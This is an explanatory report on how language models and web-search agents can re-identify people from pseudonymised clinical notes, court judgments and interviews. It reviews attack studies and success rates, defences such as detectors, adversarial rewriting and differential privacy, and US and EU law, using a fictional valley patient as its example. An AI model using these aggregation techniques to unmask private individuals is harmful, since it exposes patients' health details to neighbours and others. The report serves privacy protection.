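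The models identified one person, and the two that succeeded were small models trained on legal texts. Most answers were blank, single letters or words copied from the judgment. The researchers tested GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, on only 50 judgments, and it answered each time that the person was not named in the text. These answers may reflect training to protect privacy as much as a lack of knowledge.

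Nyffenegger and colleagues then looked at seven judgments whose subjects they had already identified by hand, using details such as the case number or the length of the sentence. No model could name any of the seven people from the judgment alone. The researchers then built a searchable collection with about 100 newspaper articles on each case and 1,000 unrelated ones. A program found the most relevant passages and gave them to the model along with a summary of the judgment. With this information, GPT-4 identified five of the seven and GPT-3.5 four.

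This improvement is striking, but the test was small and favoured the models. The researchers had collected the articles by searching for the people's names, so they knew the articles contained the answers. They also counted part of a name as correct, and each model gave a full name in only one case. In a village, a surname may be enough to identify someone, although it may also point to a whole family. Surprisingly, both models missed the two people the researchers had found easiest to identify.

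Each article typically revealed only part of the story, such as the crime or the person's home town, so the model had to combine several. Local reporting about a small place could be scattered in the same way. In Switzerland, convicted people made at least 18 requests over about a decade to change their names after someone had identified them despite the courts' anonymisation. The paper attributes these re-identifications to careless media coverage.

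Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk of re-identification was minimal "for now" in the vast majority of cases. That was a fair conclusion about models that could not search the web. An agent in 2026 can search for the newspaper articles itself, so the 2023 result now gives a court little reassurance.

### Filling in the masks

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, extended their earlier work on restoring masked words. They used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had masked direct and quasi-identifiers by hand. Their system fills in one mask at a time from background documents, using each answer as a clue to the rest. It now repeats the process in several orders and combines the results by voting.

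| Masked detail | Restored from general background | Restored when the collection included the original judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers | 6.6% | 81.5% |
| Quasi-identifiers | 16.2% | 55.2% |

The general background material consisted of court summaries and legal reports, plus news articles and blog posts that another model had written about the cases. With only this material, direct identifiers such as names and case numbers were harder for the system to restore than quasi-identifiers such as country or year, which a reader can sometimes infer from the surrounding text. With the original judgments, direct identifiers were easier to restore than quasi-identifiers.

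The figures in the table come from a model that reasons before it answers. When the originals were available, it restored 57.2% of details overall, compared with 48.7% for an otherwise similar model that doesn't reason first. With general background, the shares were 15.3% and 14.5%. Reasoning seems to have helped the system find answers already in the collection, but it could do little when the answer was missing. The model had only four billion parameters, so a larger one might infer more. *SurrogateShield* (2026) found an even lower rate in a trial of 100 queries, where a model recovered 1.53% of the values hidden behind placeholders.

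In their earlier study, Charpentier and Lison ranked a list of 127 candidate names for the European judgments. Before the system had filled in any masks, the right name was among the top ten for 28% of the documents, compared with about 8% for ten names picked at random. Filling in the masks from general background raised the figure only to 31–33%.

The results were higher for the computer-generated clinical notes of 85 patients. With every mask in place, the right patient was among the top ten for 57% of the notes, compared with 12% for random picks. The researchers warn that the generating software may have left unrealistic clues in the notes. Still, a clinic employee who can open a patient list is in a similar position, and placeholders alone would not stop that person from making a shortlist.

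### Why the rates differ

The clearest explanation comes from experiments in which researchers changed only what the model could read. GPT-4 identified none of seven Swiss defendants without newspaper articles about them, and five with the articles. Charpentier and Lison's system restored nearly four times as many details when the original judgments were in its collection. For Patient 7, the equivalent source would be a web page about the centenary lunch or the clinic's own patient list.

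The percentages also depend heavily on which records are counted. Li's six matches are a quarter of the 24 scientists who mentioned published work but 5% of all 125 scientists. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to publish the whole set, while the higher one is more relevant to a scientist who has just described a published paper. In the valley, an average over all the clinic's notes would hide how much easier it is to identify a patient with stiff-person syndrome than one with a sore throat.

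Comparing the rates directly can also mislead because the studies define success differently. Depending on the study, an identification can mean finding an unnamed viewer among 1,000 Netflix users, giving a defendant's surname, or finding a paper with several authors. These differences matter less in a small community, where any of those results might be enough for a neighbour to work out who the person is.

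Most of the low rates come from obsolete systems, so BERT's 0.34% and the single success in the Swiss judgments are poor guides to what an agent could do today. The higher rates from 2026 are also poor guides, because they mostly describe people with publications or public web pages. The evidence lacks an experiment in which a current agent receives real clinical notes about private individuals and can search the web. Ethics boards are unlikely to approve one without strict safeguards.

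Researchers also had to discard guesses they couldn't confirm, which probably removed private people from the results more often than public ones. If an agent had correctly named a retired teacher who appears on one school web page, the researchers might have found too little evidence to count her, even though her neighbours would know at once that the name was right.

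## What protects records before a model reads them?

A custodian can alter the notes, control where the model runs, or do both. Each option has drawbacks, including a weakness when the records come from a small community.

| Option | What it removes | What it costs | How it can fail in a small place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or generalising details | Whatever the custodian recognises as identifying | Facts the task may need | An outsider doesn't notice which local details are revealing |
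| Realistic substitute names | Real names and the visible gaps they would leave | Some accuracy in later processing | The rest of the note still fits one resident |
| Rewriting tested against an attacking model | Details the attacker could use | Computing time and some meaning | The attacker doesn't know what neighbours know |
| Synthetic records | The direct tie between a record and a patient | Rare cases | There are too few patients to imitate |
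| Differential privacy | Most of one person's influence on a result | Accuracy | The noise swamps small counts |
| A local model without web access | Transfers to outside companies | Some of the model's ability | The staff who read its answers know the patients |

### Finding what to remove

Software can remove only what it detects. Some detectors are hand-written rules that recognise telephone numbers, and others are language models that read the whole note. They miss different things, so it helps to run several. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, ran 13 detectors on 400 German hospital discharge letters and replaced everything that at least one of them flagged, except dates. Only one of the 2,800 mentions of people remained. The software also altered about 13% of the text that identified nobody. Requiring two detectors to agree would leave more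 of that text unchanged, but in a test on a collection of emails, it raised the number of names left visible from 152 to 1,816.

People's names were the easiest identifiers to remove. Even excluding dates, 9.5% of the letters still contained at least one identifier. In a separate collection of news and other texts, the detectors found 99% of the identifying words in English but only 61% in Arabic. They may miss even more in records from a community that speaks a minority language, though the study didn't test one.

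A detector may also miss local names because it doesn't recognise them as names. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, studied 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. Staff there write "TCH" for the hospital and refer to buildings and operating rooms by name or code. Given only the standard Safe Harbor categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers, including 61 local ones like these. When the researchers added four local categories to the instructions, the model caught 48 of the 61.

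The annotators who had marked up the notes by hand had missed many of the same terms. An expert reviewed 49 words that models had redacted but the annotators had not, and judged all of them to be identifying. After the researchers corrected the markup on the ten notes with the most disagreements, recall on those notes fell from 97% to 85% with the standard instructions and reached 98% with the instructions that included local categories. Another hospital should expect a smaller gain, because the researchers chose the ten worst cases and wrote the local instructions after studying errors in the same collection. Still, a detector can score well because the people who marked up the test notes missed the same terms it did. For the Tarrow valley, the list of local terms would have to include the school, the farms and the annual events, and a resident would have to write it.

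Details other than names can also reveal who a patient is. In *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned*, Casey, Dunbar and colleagues (2025) grouped similar sentences from about 89,000 discharge summaries written at three hospitals in the Edinburgh area, then read the groups that looked risky. They found six kinds of indirect identifier: unusual diseases or events, social circumstances, places and organisations, mental health, police and crime. When one kind appeared in a patient's report, others often appeared in that patient's later reports.

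In *Evaluating LLMs' Potential to Identify Rare Patient Identifiers in Patient Health Records* (2025), Falis, Gruber and colleagues from the same Edinburgh group had a language model search for such details. They concluded that this could work, but many of the details the model flagged were false alarms or could not identify anyone. Checking false alarms would take up a lot of staff time at a hospital with 89,000 summaries. A valley clinic has far fewer notes, so a member of staff could check every flag. That person would need to know the valley, because "retired schoolteacher" could identify someone there but look like a false alarm to a reviewer in Edinburgh.

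### Placeholders or substitute names

Software can replace each name it finds with a placeholder or a realistic substitute. Substitutes protect better when the software misses a real name, because readers can't easily tell it from the false names around it.

Maier and colleagues compared the two by giving a language model one mention of a person and ten candidate names, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. On European court judgments, the model chose correctly 99.5% of the time from the original text, 34% from text with placeholders and 11% from text with substitutes. The researchers suspect that placeholders did worse than substitutes because the model had memorised the judgments, which are public. It would have been able to recall the real name when it saw a placeholder, but a false name would have misled it. On the discharge letters, which are not public, both methods kept the model's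 accuracy close to that of guessing.

Models have probably memorised nothing about Ruth Pellow, so a false name would add little protection for her. It could also harm another resident if the software picks a common local surname, because the note may appear to describe that resident and neighbours may believe she has the disease. A clinic that uses false names should check them against its patient list.

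### Counting who is still identifiable

Most tests of these tools measure what share of the marked details they remove. This treats every detail as equally revealing, so a tool can score well if it removes a hundred mentions of "woman" but misses a date of birth. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates whether anyone could still identify the person.

The researchers started with real US census records and chose people who could be identified with more than 90% confidence from five details, such as state, occupation and date of birth. They added an invented direct identifier to each record, and GPT-4.1 wrote a medical conversation, a meeting or a chatbot exchange containing all six details. An anonymisation tool then processed the text, and a model tried to recover the details from what was left. If it recovered the direct identifier, the person counted as re-identified.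 Otherwise, the researchers used Rocher and colleagues' formula to calculate the chance that a match was correct, and counted the person as re-identified if that chance exceeded 20%, which corresponds to fewer than five people sharing the details.

| Tool | Details stated plainly | Details in unusual wording | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio (Microsoft's free detector) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
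| Azure (Microsoft's commercial service) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, one redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Repeated rewriting, told exactly which details matter | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated rewriting, given Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

Azure did well partly by deleting a lot of harmless text. The last two rows use the same model and method but different lists of details. In both, one copy of GPT-4.1 attacks the text and another rewrites it to defeat the attack. In the easiest texts, this left 2% of people identifiable with the right list and 56% with a generic one.

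Few tools did much about details that the text only implied, such as which school a record refers to when it mentions the school's centenary. A custodian of records in a small community is therefore likely to gain more from a good list of what identifies people there than from a more advanced tool.

### Rewriting until an attacker fails

A model can help write that list. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) introduces a system called AURA and tests it on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews with professionals. The study uses these 53 because an agent with web search had already found a likely match for each.

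AURA first has a model with web search read an interview and list anything that might identify the speaker, beyond eight standard attributes such as age and occupation. A model then infers those attributes from the text and rewrites it to hide them, repeating this until it can infer nothing or reaches a limit. AURA compares the result with the original to find the changed passages. It then writes several replacements for those passages alone and selects the version that reveals least. If versions tie, it selects the one that loses the least useful content.

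The researchers then ran new agents on the rewritten interviews. They measured what each method preserved by checking 4,758 pairs of facts, each combining a detail of the speaker's background with something the speaker had said.

| Method | Interviews re-identified, of 53 | Fact pairs preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
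| Repeated rewriting, eight standard attributes | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with a list for each interview | 7 | 76.1% |
| Word-by-word noise, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The attacker in this table is GPT-5.4-mini, which succeeded most often of the three the researchers tried. The list of attributes again affected how many interviews remained identifiable. When AURA used GPT-4.1 for the rewriting, 14 interviews remained identifiable with the eight standard attributes and 6 with a separate list for each interview.

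The version of AURA in the table rewrites with an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers. However, a different model with web access wrote the lists, and it had to read the original interviews to do so. A clinic that copied this design would send its unprotected notes outside the clinic to get its list. Someone who knows the valley could write the list instead.

The attacking agents also knew only what they could find online. The experiment did not include readers who already knew the speakers.

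### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. Adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The custodian chooses ε, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The guarantee holds whatever the reader already knows, even the diagnosis of every other patient in the community.

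To publish a count with differential privacy, the clinic adds a random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, whose scale the clinic chooses. One patient can change a count by at most 1, so a scale of 1 gives ε = 1, which means that one patient's presence can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the scale, or about 1.4 here.

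An error of 1.4 is negligible in a count of 3,000, at about 0.05%, but it is nearly half of Dunmere's count of three lung cancer cases. If the clinic rounded the noisy figure to a whole number, it would publish the correct 3 only about 39% of the time, and zero or a negative number about 4% of the time. Publishing more statistics would require more noise in each one. If every patient could affect ten published counts and the clinic wanted the same overall protection, each count would need noise with a standard deviation of about 14.

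Researchers have adapted the idea to text by replacing words with randomly chosen ones, making words similar to the original more likely to be chosen. In *DP-IPI*, Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) rewrote hospital admission notes in two ways, changing either every word or only the indirect identifiers. They then trained a model on summaries of the original notes and tested whether it could match each rewritten note to its patient.

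| Version of the notes | Correct patient, 500 candidates | Correct patient, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| De-identified only | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Every word rewritten | 10.0% | 26.8% |
| Only indirect identifiers rewritten | 8.0% | 26.0% |

Rewriting only the indirect identifiers protected patients about as well as rewriting everything, and it preserved far more of the medical content. Both methods made errors. In an invented example, rewriting every word changed "methadone" to "meth", while selective rewriting changed a thirty-year smoking habit to fifty months of alcohol use. Reducing the number of candidates from 500 to 50 roughly tripled the re-identification success rate, which suggests a higher risk for patients of small clinics.

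The selective method also depends on finding the right words. Its detector found 97% of expressions of time but only 37% of details about the patient's circumstances, the category closest to Patient 7's fall at the lunch. The test included only 30 such details, so the 37% figure is rough.

The mathematical guarantee is weak here. The table uses ε = 25 for each word, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 72 billion, so any evidence that these notes are protected comes from measurements of the rewritten text rather than from the guarantee. Stronger noise (a lower ε) soon ruins the text. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested low values of ε on 102 intensive-care notes, and fewer than ten of the marked links between drugs and disorders survived. Results were better when a language model redacted the notes before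 noise was added.

None of this suits the nurse's request. She wants advice about one woman's dose, and the answer should depend on that woman's record.

### Inventing the patients

Synthetic data replace real records with invented ones that follow similar patterns. A custodian trains a model on the real notes and has it write new ones, which students or software developers can use without seeing a patient's file.

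However, a model that generates synthetic notes may memorise real patients and reproduce them. Patients with unique conditions are especially vulnerable, according to an MIT News (2026) report on research into this risk in models trained on health records. Differential privacy during training can limit memorisation, but Krčo and colleagues point out that it needs many documents. The valley has only one patient with stiff-person syndrome, so a generator that reproduces the illness faithfully has little to copy except her, while one that protects her will probably leave the disease out. Synthetic notes could help the clinic test a new appointment system, but a researcher studying rare diseases would learn very little from them.

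Synthetic notes are also useful for training detectors. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes a Dutch detector with one version trained on real notes and another on synthetic ones. A small clinic could use a detector trained on synthetic notes without contributing its own patients' files.

### Keeping the notes on site

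The clinic can also leave the notes as they are and run the model on its own computer, so that no outside company receives them. If the model has no web access, it also can't find the school's photographs or send a revealing search query.

How much these protections reduce a model's performance depends on the task. *PrivMeSA*, the study in which a local model consults remote specialists, also measured how well models performed alone on emergency cases.

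| Model working alone | Diagnosis | Home or hospital | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local model | 20.8% | 65.5% | 48.5% |
| Same model after training on the tasks | 30.5% | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| Remote model with the full record | 43.0% | 71.5% | 62.3% |

After training, the local model predicted almost as well as the remote one whether a patient would go home. It remained much worse at diagnosis, where the remote model's wider medical knowledge helped. The local model has 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a clinic that could afford hardware for a larger one would lose less accuracy. A small model may be good enough for a report on the year's falls.

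Hospitals sometimes compromise by using commercial models through a cloud service that has agreed not to keep the notes or train on them, as Palacios and colleagues did. The agreement limits what the provider may do with the notes, but the provider still receives them.

Running the model on site does not prevent staff who know the patients from recognising them. Local computers are also vulnerable to theft. MIT News cites 747 breaches of US health data in two years, each affecting more than 500 people.

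### Why some results look safe and others don't

In a post also called *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) sums up the German study by saying that with enough detectors, "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe". RAT-Bench and the AURA experiments suggest the opposite. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of models that de-identify clinical notes, warns that claims of the best performance are hard to support because researchers test on different datasets. The studies compared here also differ in what they count as a failure.

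The main failures Maier and colleagues counted were a name left in the text and a successful link between two documents about the same person. Patient 7's note contains no names, so it would get a perfect score for hiding names without any changes. The researchers had also inserted artificial names into the German letters, which were already de-identified, and they left all dates in place.

Maier and colleagues' attempts to link letters succeeded 0.71% of the time, which was no better than guessing. But the same attack succeeded only 2.73% of the time on the unprotected letters, partly because more than half of the patients had just one letter. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the low success rate reflects the letters more than the protection. Their study is strong evidence that software can now remove names from German clinical text, but it has little bearing on whether a neighbour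 could recognise the patient.

The pessimistic studies address a question closer to the valley's, but their subjects are unusually easy to identify. RAT-Bench selected people for that reason, and all 53 speakers in AURA had already been matched. The re-identification rates in these studies would overstate the risk to a patient with a sore throat, but they are the better guide to the risk for Patient 7, who has a rare disease and a distinctive history.

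Even RAT-Bench is too lenient in one respect, because it measures each person against the whole US population and uses no place smaller than a state. A description that fits five of the valley's 2,400 residents would, at the same rate, fit about 700,000 Americans. RAT-Bench would rate it as safe, but someone who knew the note came from the valley would have five people to consider.

### Two versions of Patient 7's note

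*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) argues that different uses of a text need different anonymisation, and that choosing between privacy and usefulness means deciding how much risk is acceptable for a particular task. Patient 7's note shows why. Suppose the clinic claims payment by type of appointment and wants a model to prepare a billing summary:

> Claim 318. Adult. Appointment after a fall, no fracture. Medication review requested.

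The summary leaves out the disease, the drug, the valley and the lunch, none of which the insurer needs. Thousands of people could fit the description that remains. If the insurer also required a diagnosis code, the summary would give much less protection.

A researcher studying stiff-person syndrome needs almost the reverse:

> Case 12. Woman, 60–69. Stiff-person syndrome. Stiffness worse since shortly before diagnosis. Fell about two months after diagnosis, no fracture. Takes diazepam, dose under review.

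The diagnosis has to stay, but the occupation, the valley and the lunch can go. The months can go too, because the researcher needs only the order of events and the time between them. A common alternative is to shift all of a patient's dates by the same amount, but that would fail if the note still mentioned the lunch. Anyone could find the lunch's real date on the school's website and work out the shift.

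The two versions carry different codes so that nobody who obtains both can join them by code. The research version also has to omit the clinic's name. Ruth Pellow's record would be one of roughly 60 to 120 cases of the disease in a national collection covering 60 million people, but in a file labelled "Tarrow valley clinic", the diagnosis alone would probably identify her to anyone who knew of her illness.

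### A test before release

A clinic can check its edited notes before a model or an outside researcher receives them. The methods above suggest this order:

1. Write down what the task needs and delete everything else.
2. Ask a resident for a list of local names, events and nicknames, and search the notes for them.
3. Run several detectors and have a person check what they flag.
4. Have a model on the clinic's own computer try to infer the patient's home, job and identity from each note, and edit whatever gives them away.
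5. Give the edited notes to a reader from the community and ask whom they describe.

For the last step, the clinic needs a reader who lives in the valley and is already allowed to see patient records, because showing them to anyone else would itself be a disclosure. The reader should not have worked on the files being tested, because they might then identify a patient from memory rather than from the details in the record. *Beyond De-Identification* (2025) sorts indirect identifiers into nine categories with acquaintances, relatives and medical staff in mind, and these categories could help the clinic decide what to ask about.

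The reader should see everything the recipient will see, including the letterhead and any other notes about the same person. For each note, the reader names the person if they can, and says how sure they are and which detail led them to the name. A confident wrong name also counts as a failure. After the clinic removes the revealing detail, a different reader has to repeat the test, because the first one now knows the answer.

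The clinic should start with the notes of its most unusual patients instead of a random sample. If a reader recognises nobody in 20 notes, the true recognition rate among similar notes could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

The clinic also has to repeat the test when its forms or software change. Casey and colleagues checked a commercial tool already in use in Scotland. It scored 80% on patient numbers and dates, against a target of more than 95%, because the hospitals' documents had changed since the tool was trained.

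Sometimes the reader will identify Patient 7 from the disease alone. The researcher needs to know the disease, so more editing won't help, and the clinic would have to ask Ruth Pellow for permission or leave her out of the study.

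## When does the law count a pseudonymised record as identifiable?

Whether the clinic needs Ruth Pellow's permission depends partly on whether the edited note still counts as information about an identifiable person. Health-privacy, data-protection and public-records laws all use some version of this test. They differ on who must be able to identify her and how much time, money and skill that person could use.

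### An expert names 18 patients out of 20

In October 1997 the Southern Illinoisan, a daily newspaper in Carbondale, asked the Illinois Department of Public Health for the state's records of neuroblastoma since 1985. The newspaper wanted to know whether cases of this childhood cancer, which affects about nine in every million children born, were clustered. It asked only for the type of cancer, the date of diagnosis and the ZIP code. The department refused, at first citing a law on medical studies. In court it relied on a different state law, which made confidential "any group of facts that tends to lead to the identity" of a patient.

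To defend its refusal, the department asked Latanya Sweeney, who had found Governor Weld's medical record, to try to name the patients. The Illinois Supreme Court's 2006 opinion in *Southern Illinoisan v. Illinois Department of Public Health*, available on FindLaw, describes her experiment. She used a laptop, a spreadsheet program and about $2,000 worth of publicly available data. She gave a single correct name for 18 of 20 registry entries, and a pair of names, one of them correct, for each of the other two.

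The court ordered the department to release the records anyway. It found the statute unclear about whether an expert or an ordinary person had to be able to identify the patients. Illinois law presumes that public records are open, so the court considered whether the general public could identify them. Sweeney had testified that the work was easy, but the department called no other witness who had repeated it. At one stage she had searched for a feature shared by far too many patients, then recognised and corrected the mistake, which the judges took as a sign of how much expertise the work required.

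That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the trial judge's earlier decision to seal Sweeney's account of her method because it might serve as an "instruction book" for others. If others could repeat the experiment by following written instructions, the main obstacle was that few people knew the method.

The lower courts had also stressed that the registry entries mostly confirmed names Sweeney had found elsewhere. But that confirmation mattered, since she testified that she could have named patients without the registry, though not "with this kind of accuracy". If an outsider already suspected that Patient 7 was one of four retired teachers, the note would similarly help confirm which one.

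The Supreme Court was reassured by the trial judge's order forbidding the newspaper to identify anyone. The order restrained the newspaper, but it would have done little to stop a reader who saw the records in print from identifying people.

### The neighbours of 26 children

A New York appeals court had reached the opposite result four years earlier, without any experiment. Donald Hassig, an environmental campaigner, had asked for records of cancer diagnoses and deaths in St. Lawrence County from 1976 to 1997. He was willing to leave out cases where a ZIP code had two or fewer records in a year.

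The opinion in *Hassig v. New York State Department of Health*, published by FindLaw, shows that this exclusion would not have protected 26 of the 81 children diagnosed with cancer in the county. Eighteen of the 26 were the only children in their ZIP code diagnosed that year, and each of the other eight had a unique combination of age group, sex, year and ZIP code. The exclusion probably missed these children because it counted patients of all ages, so a ZIP code could pass with one child and several adults.

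The court held that the records could identify patients when combined with other information, "including community knowledge". A neighbour who knew that a child had been ill might learn which cancer the child had. *Cancer data withheld on chance of patient identification* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2002) reports that Bob Freeman, the state's adviser on open government, had recommended releasing the records because they would not identify anyone. He may have been right about readers who knew nobody in the county.

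The two courts were interpreting different statutes. The New York court relied partly on a federal law covering information that "could lead to the identification of" a cancer patient, which is arguably broader than the Illinois wording. The Illinois court also received no evidence about what neighbours could work out. For a custodian in the Tarrow valley, the New York approach is the safer guide because it includes the readers most likely to recognise Patient 7.

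### Hiring the expert's skill

According to the Illinois courts, Sweeney had needed to know that useful data existed and where to look for it, combine several sources, and notice when a result made no sense. The appellate court wondered whether two or two thousand people in Illinois could repeat her work. By 2026, anyone with access to an AI agent could ask it to attempt those steps.

The cost of re-identification has also fallen. Sweeney's $2,000 comes to about $110 for each of her 18 single correct names, while Lermen and colleagues' agent cost roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The tasks differed, though, because the agent was looking for adults with professional profiles online, while Sweeney was looking for children who had cancer decades ago. She also had to fill in forms to get some of her data, which came by post on CDs. None of the studies described here repeated the neuroblastoma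 experiment with a language model.

The court's test could therefore give a different answer today. A department facing the same request could give the 20 entries to several untrained people with a subscription to a language model. If they named most of the patients, the court would have the evidence it found missing in 2006. Sweeney later came close to providing that evidence without a model, when a temporary worker with no technical training matched five difficult hospital records to news stories.

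Two parts of the Illinois reasoning don't depend on skill at re-identification. The department would still have to prove that the exemption applied, and residents would still have a strong interest in knowing about cancer clusters. A court could still doubt an experiment in which a model easily named famous patients but no one else.

Jacqueline Klosek, a lawyer at Goodwin, argues in *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn’t a Safe Legal Harbor* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) that the legal question is moving from whether a company removed identifiers to whether a "reasonably capable actor" could restore them with current methods. Her example is a 2025 US Justice Department data security programme, under which anonymising data generally doesn't exempt them. The main US rule on health records, however, still begins with a list of identifiers.

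### The Safe Harbor list applied to Patient 7

Safe Harbor spares a custodian most of the work of imagining who might read a record. The custodian removes 18 kinds of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names, places smaller than a state, and dates more exact than a year (including ages over 89)
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
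- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

If the Tarrow valley were in the United States, the rule would affect the nurse's note as follows.

| Detail in the note | Under Safe Harbor |
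|---|---|
| "Patient 7" | Can stay if the clinic didn't derive the code from information about her and keeps the lookup table to itself |
| Woman in her sixties | Can stay |
| Retired schoolteacher | Not listed, so can stay unless it counts as a unique characteristic |
| Tarrow valley | Has to go |
| Stiff-person syndrome | Not listed, so can usually stay |
| March and May | Have to go, though the year can stay |
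| Centenary lunch | Not listed by name, but it reveals the date of her fall |
| Diazepam | Can stay |

The list requires the clinic to remove the valley and the months, which would make Patient 7 much harder to identify. Whether it also covers the lunch is less clear. A careful custodian would delete the lunch, because anyone who looked up the event would find a date that the rule requires the clinic to remove. Software that searches for dates and place names would probably leave it in.

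The 20,000-person rule applies only to ZIP codes. A custodian can keep the first three digits if all the ZIP codes that begin with them together contain more than 20,000 people. Otherwise the custodian must replace the digits with 000. Town and county names must be removed whatever their population. The valley's 2,400 residents would therefore be counted only as part of a larger postal area, which in most of the country would be well above the threshold. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) lists only 17 three-digit areas that fell below it in the 2000 census.

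A population of 20,000 is too small to conceal someone with a very rare disease. If stiff-person syndrome affects one or two people per million, the chance that nobody else in an area just over the threshold has it is between 96% and 98%. The three digits and the diagnosis would then describe one person, even without her age or occupation. To identify her, an outsider would still need a source that connected her name to the disease.

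### What the custodian actually knows

Removing the 18 identifiers is not enough if the custodian has "actual knowledge" that the remaining details could identify someone. HHS interprets this as clear and direct knowledge. Having read studies about re-identification doesn't count, because HHS does not expect custodians to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills.

This interpretation dates from 2012 and rests on much the same assumption as the Illinois decision. A clinic manager could read every experiment with web-searching agents and still use Safe Harbor, because knowing that a method exists is different from knowing that it would work on the clinic's notes. Jiang and colleagues object that the text Safe Harbor leaves in place can still reveal who patients are, but that criticism would not by itself change the clinic's position.

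The nurse knows that Ruth Pellow fell in front of a room full of guests, so if the edited note still mentions the lunch, she knows that any of them could recognise it. That looks very much like actual knowledge. A data manager in another city who prepared the same note might not know this. In a small community, then, a record that would pass elsewhere can fail because the staff know their patients.

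Once data are de-identified, the privacy rule lets the custodian use or disclose them "for any purpose without restriction", as HHS puts it, although other laws may apply. The custodian doesn't have to make the recipient sign a contract. For example, the privacy rule doesn't require a clinic to forbid the recipient from giving de-identified notes to an agent with web access.

### An expert's opinion instead of a list

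The alternative, expert determination, takes into account who will read the record. Foley's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* summarises it as a formal finding, based on statistical or scientific principles, that the risk of identification is "very small". This is the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient by combining the data with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results, but HHS sets no numerical limit for that risk.

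The expert also considers how easily someone could link each detail to another source. Mondaq's *OCR issues guidance on methods for de-identification of PHI* gives the example that demographic details carry a high risk because they appear in many public places, while blood pressure carries a lower risk because few people can see it. Patient 7's diagnosis is harder to classify. A national expert might rate its risk close to that of blood pressure, since medical files are private, but neighbours in the valley may have watched her stiffness worsen for months and heard the diagnosis from a friend.

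An expert might accept the risk of sharing the research version of her note, which omits the valley and the lunch, with a distant university bound by a contract, but should hesitate if the recipient employed people from the valley. "Reasonably available" information now includes whatever an AI agent can find for a few dollars. HHS describes experts who put a time limit on their findings because technology and public data change, which seems sensible when models improve within months.

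The nurse may not need either method. US law allows a clinic to use identifiable records for treatment and to send them to a company that has signed a contract to protect them. If the AI company has signed one, the nurse can ask about the diazepam dose even if the note is identifiable.

### European law and the means of identification

EU law has no equivalent of the 18-item list. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. A custodian deciding whether someone is identifiable must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the custodian or another person. The factors mentioned in the regulation include the cost of identification, the time it takes, the technology available and how that technology is developing. Anonymous data can therefore become personal data again as agents become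 cheaper and more capable, even if the law doesn't change.

The law also takes account of readers with special knowledge. In *OC v Commission*, decided in March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice considered a press release about a scientist suspected of misusing a research grant. The EU's anti-fraud office had left out her name but given her gender, her nationality, the size of the grant and her father's occupation. The Court found that these details together could identify her, particularly to people who worked in her field. Residents who know Ruth Pellow's career are in a similar position to those people.

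In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court considered a case in which one organisation held the names and another held only codes. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After intervening at the Spanish bank Banco Popular, it commissioned the advisory firm Deloitte to assess whether shareholders and creditors would have fared better under ordinary insolvency (Chiara, 2025). The SRB then invited those people to comment and sent some of the comments to Deloitte under codes that only the SRB could link to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

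The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If Deloitte could not reverse the codes and had no other reasonable way to identify the writers, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB knew who the writers were when it collected the comments. The SRB's duty to tell the writers about recipients depended on its own ability to identify them, so the duty applied even if Deloitte could not identify them.

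For the clinic, Patient 7's note is plainly personal data, because the clinic holds the lookup table. If the clinic sends the note to an AI company, it should normally have told Ruth Pellow that such companies might receive her information, even if the company can't tell who she is. It is harder to say whether the note is personal data for the company, because even without the lookup table, a model with web search might identify her through the school's photographs. If the nurse types Ruth's name later in the same conversation, the company can link the note to her. If the council clerk receives a copy, the note is personal data for the clerk too, who was at the lunch and can recognise her from it.

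The data protection board drafted its pseudonymisation guidelines before this ruling. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, the January 2025 draft treats data as personal whenever the custodian "or someone else" can link them to an individual. After the ruling, that is too broad to apply to every recipient. The board consulted 115 participants in December 2025 on how to respond, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

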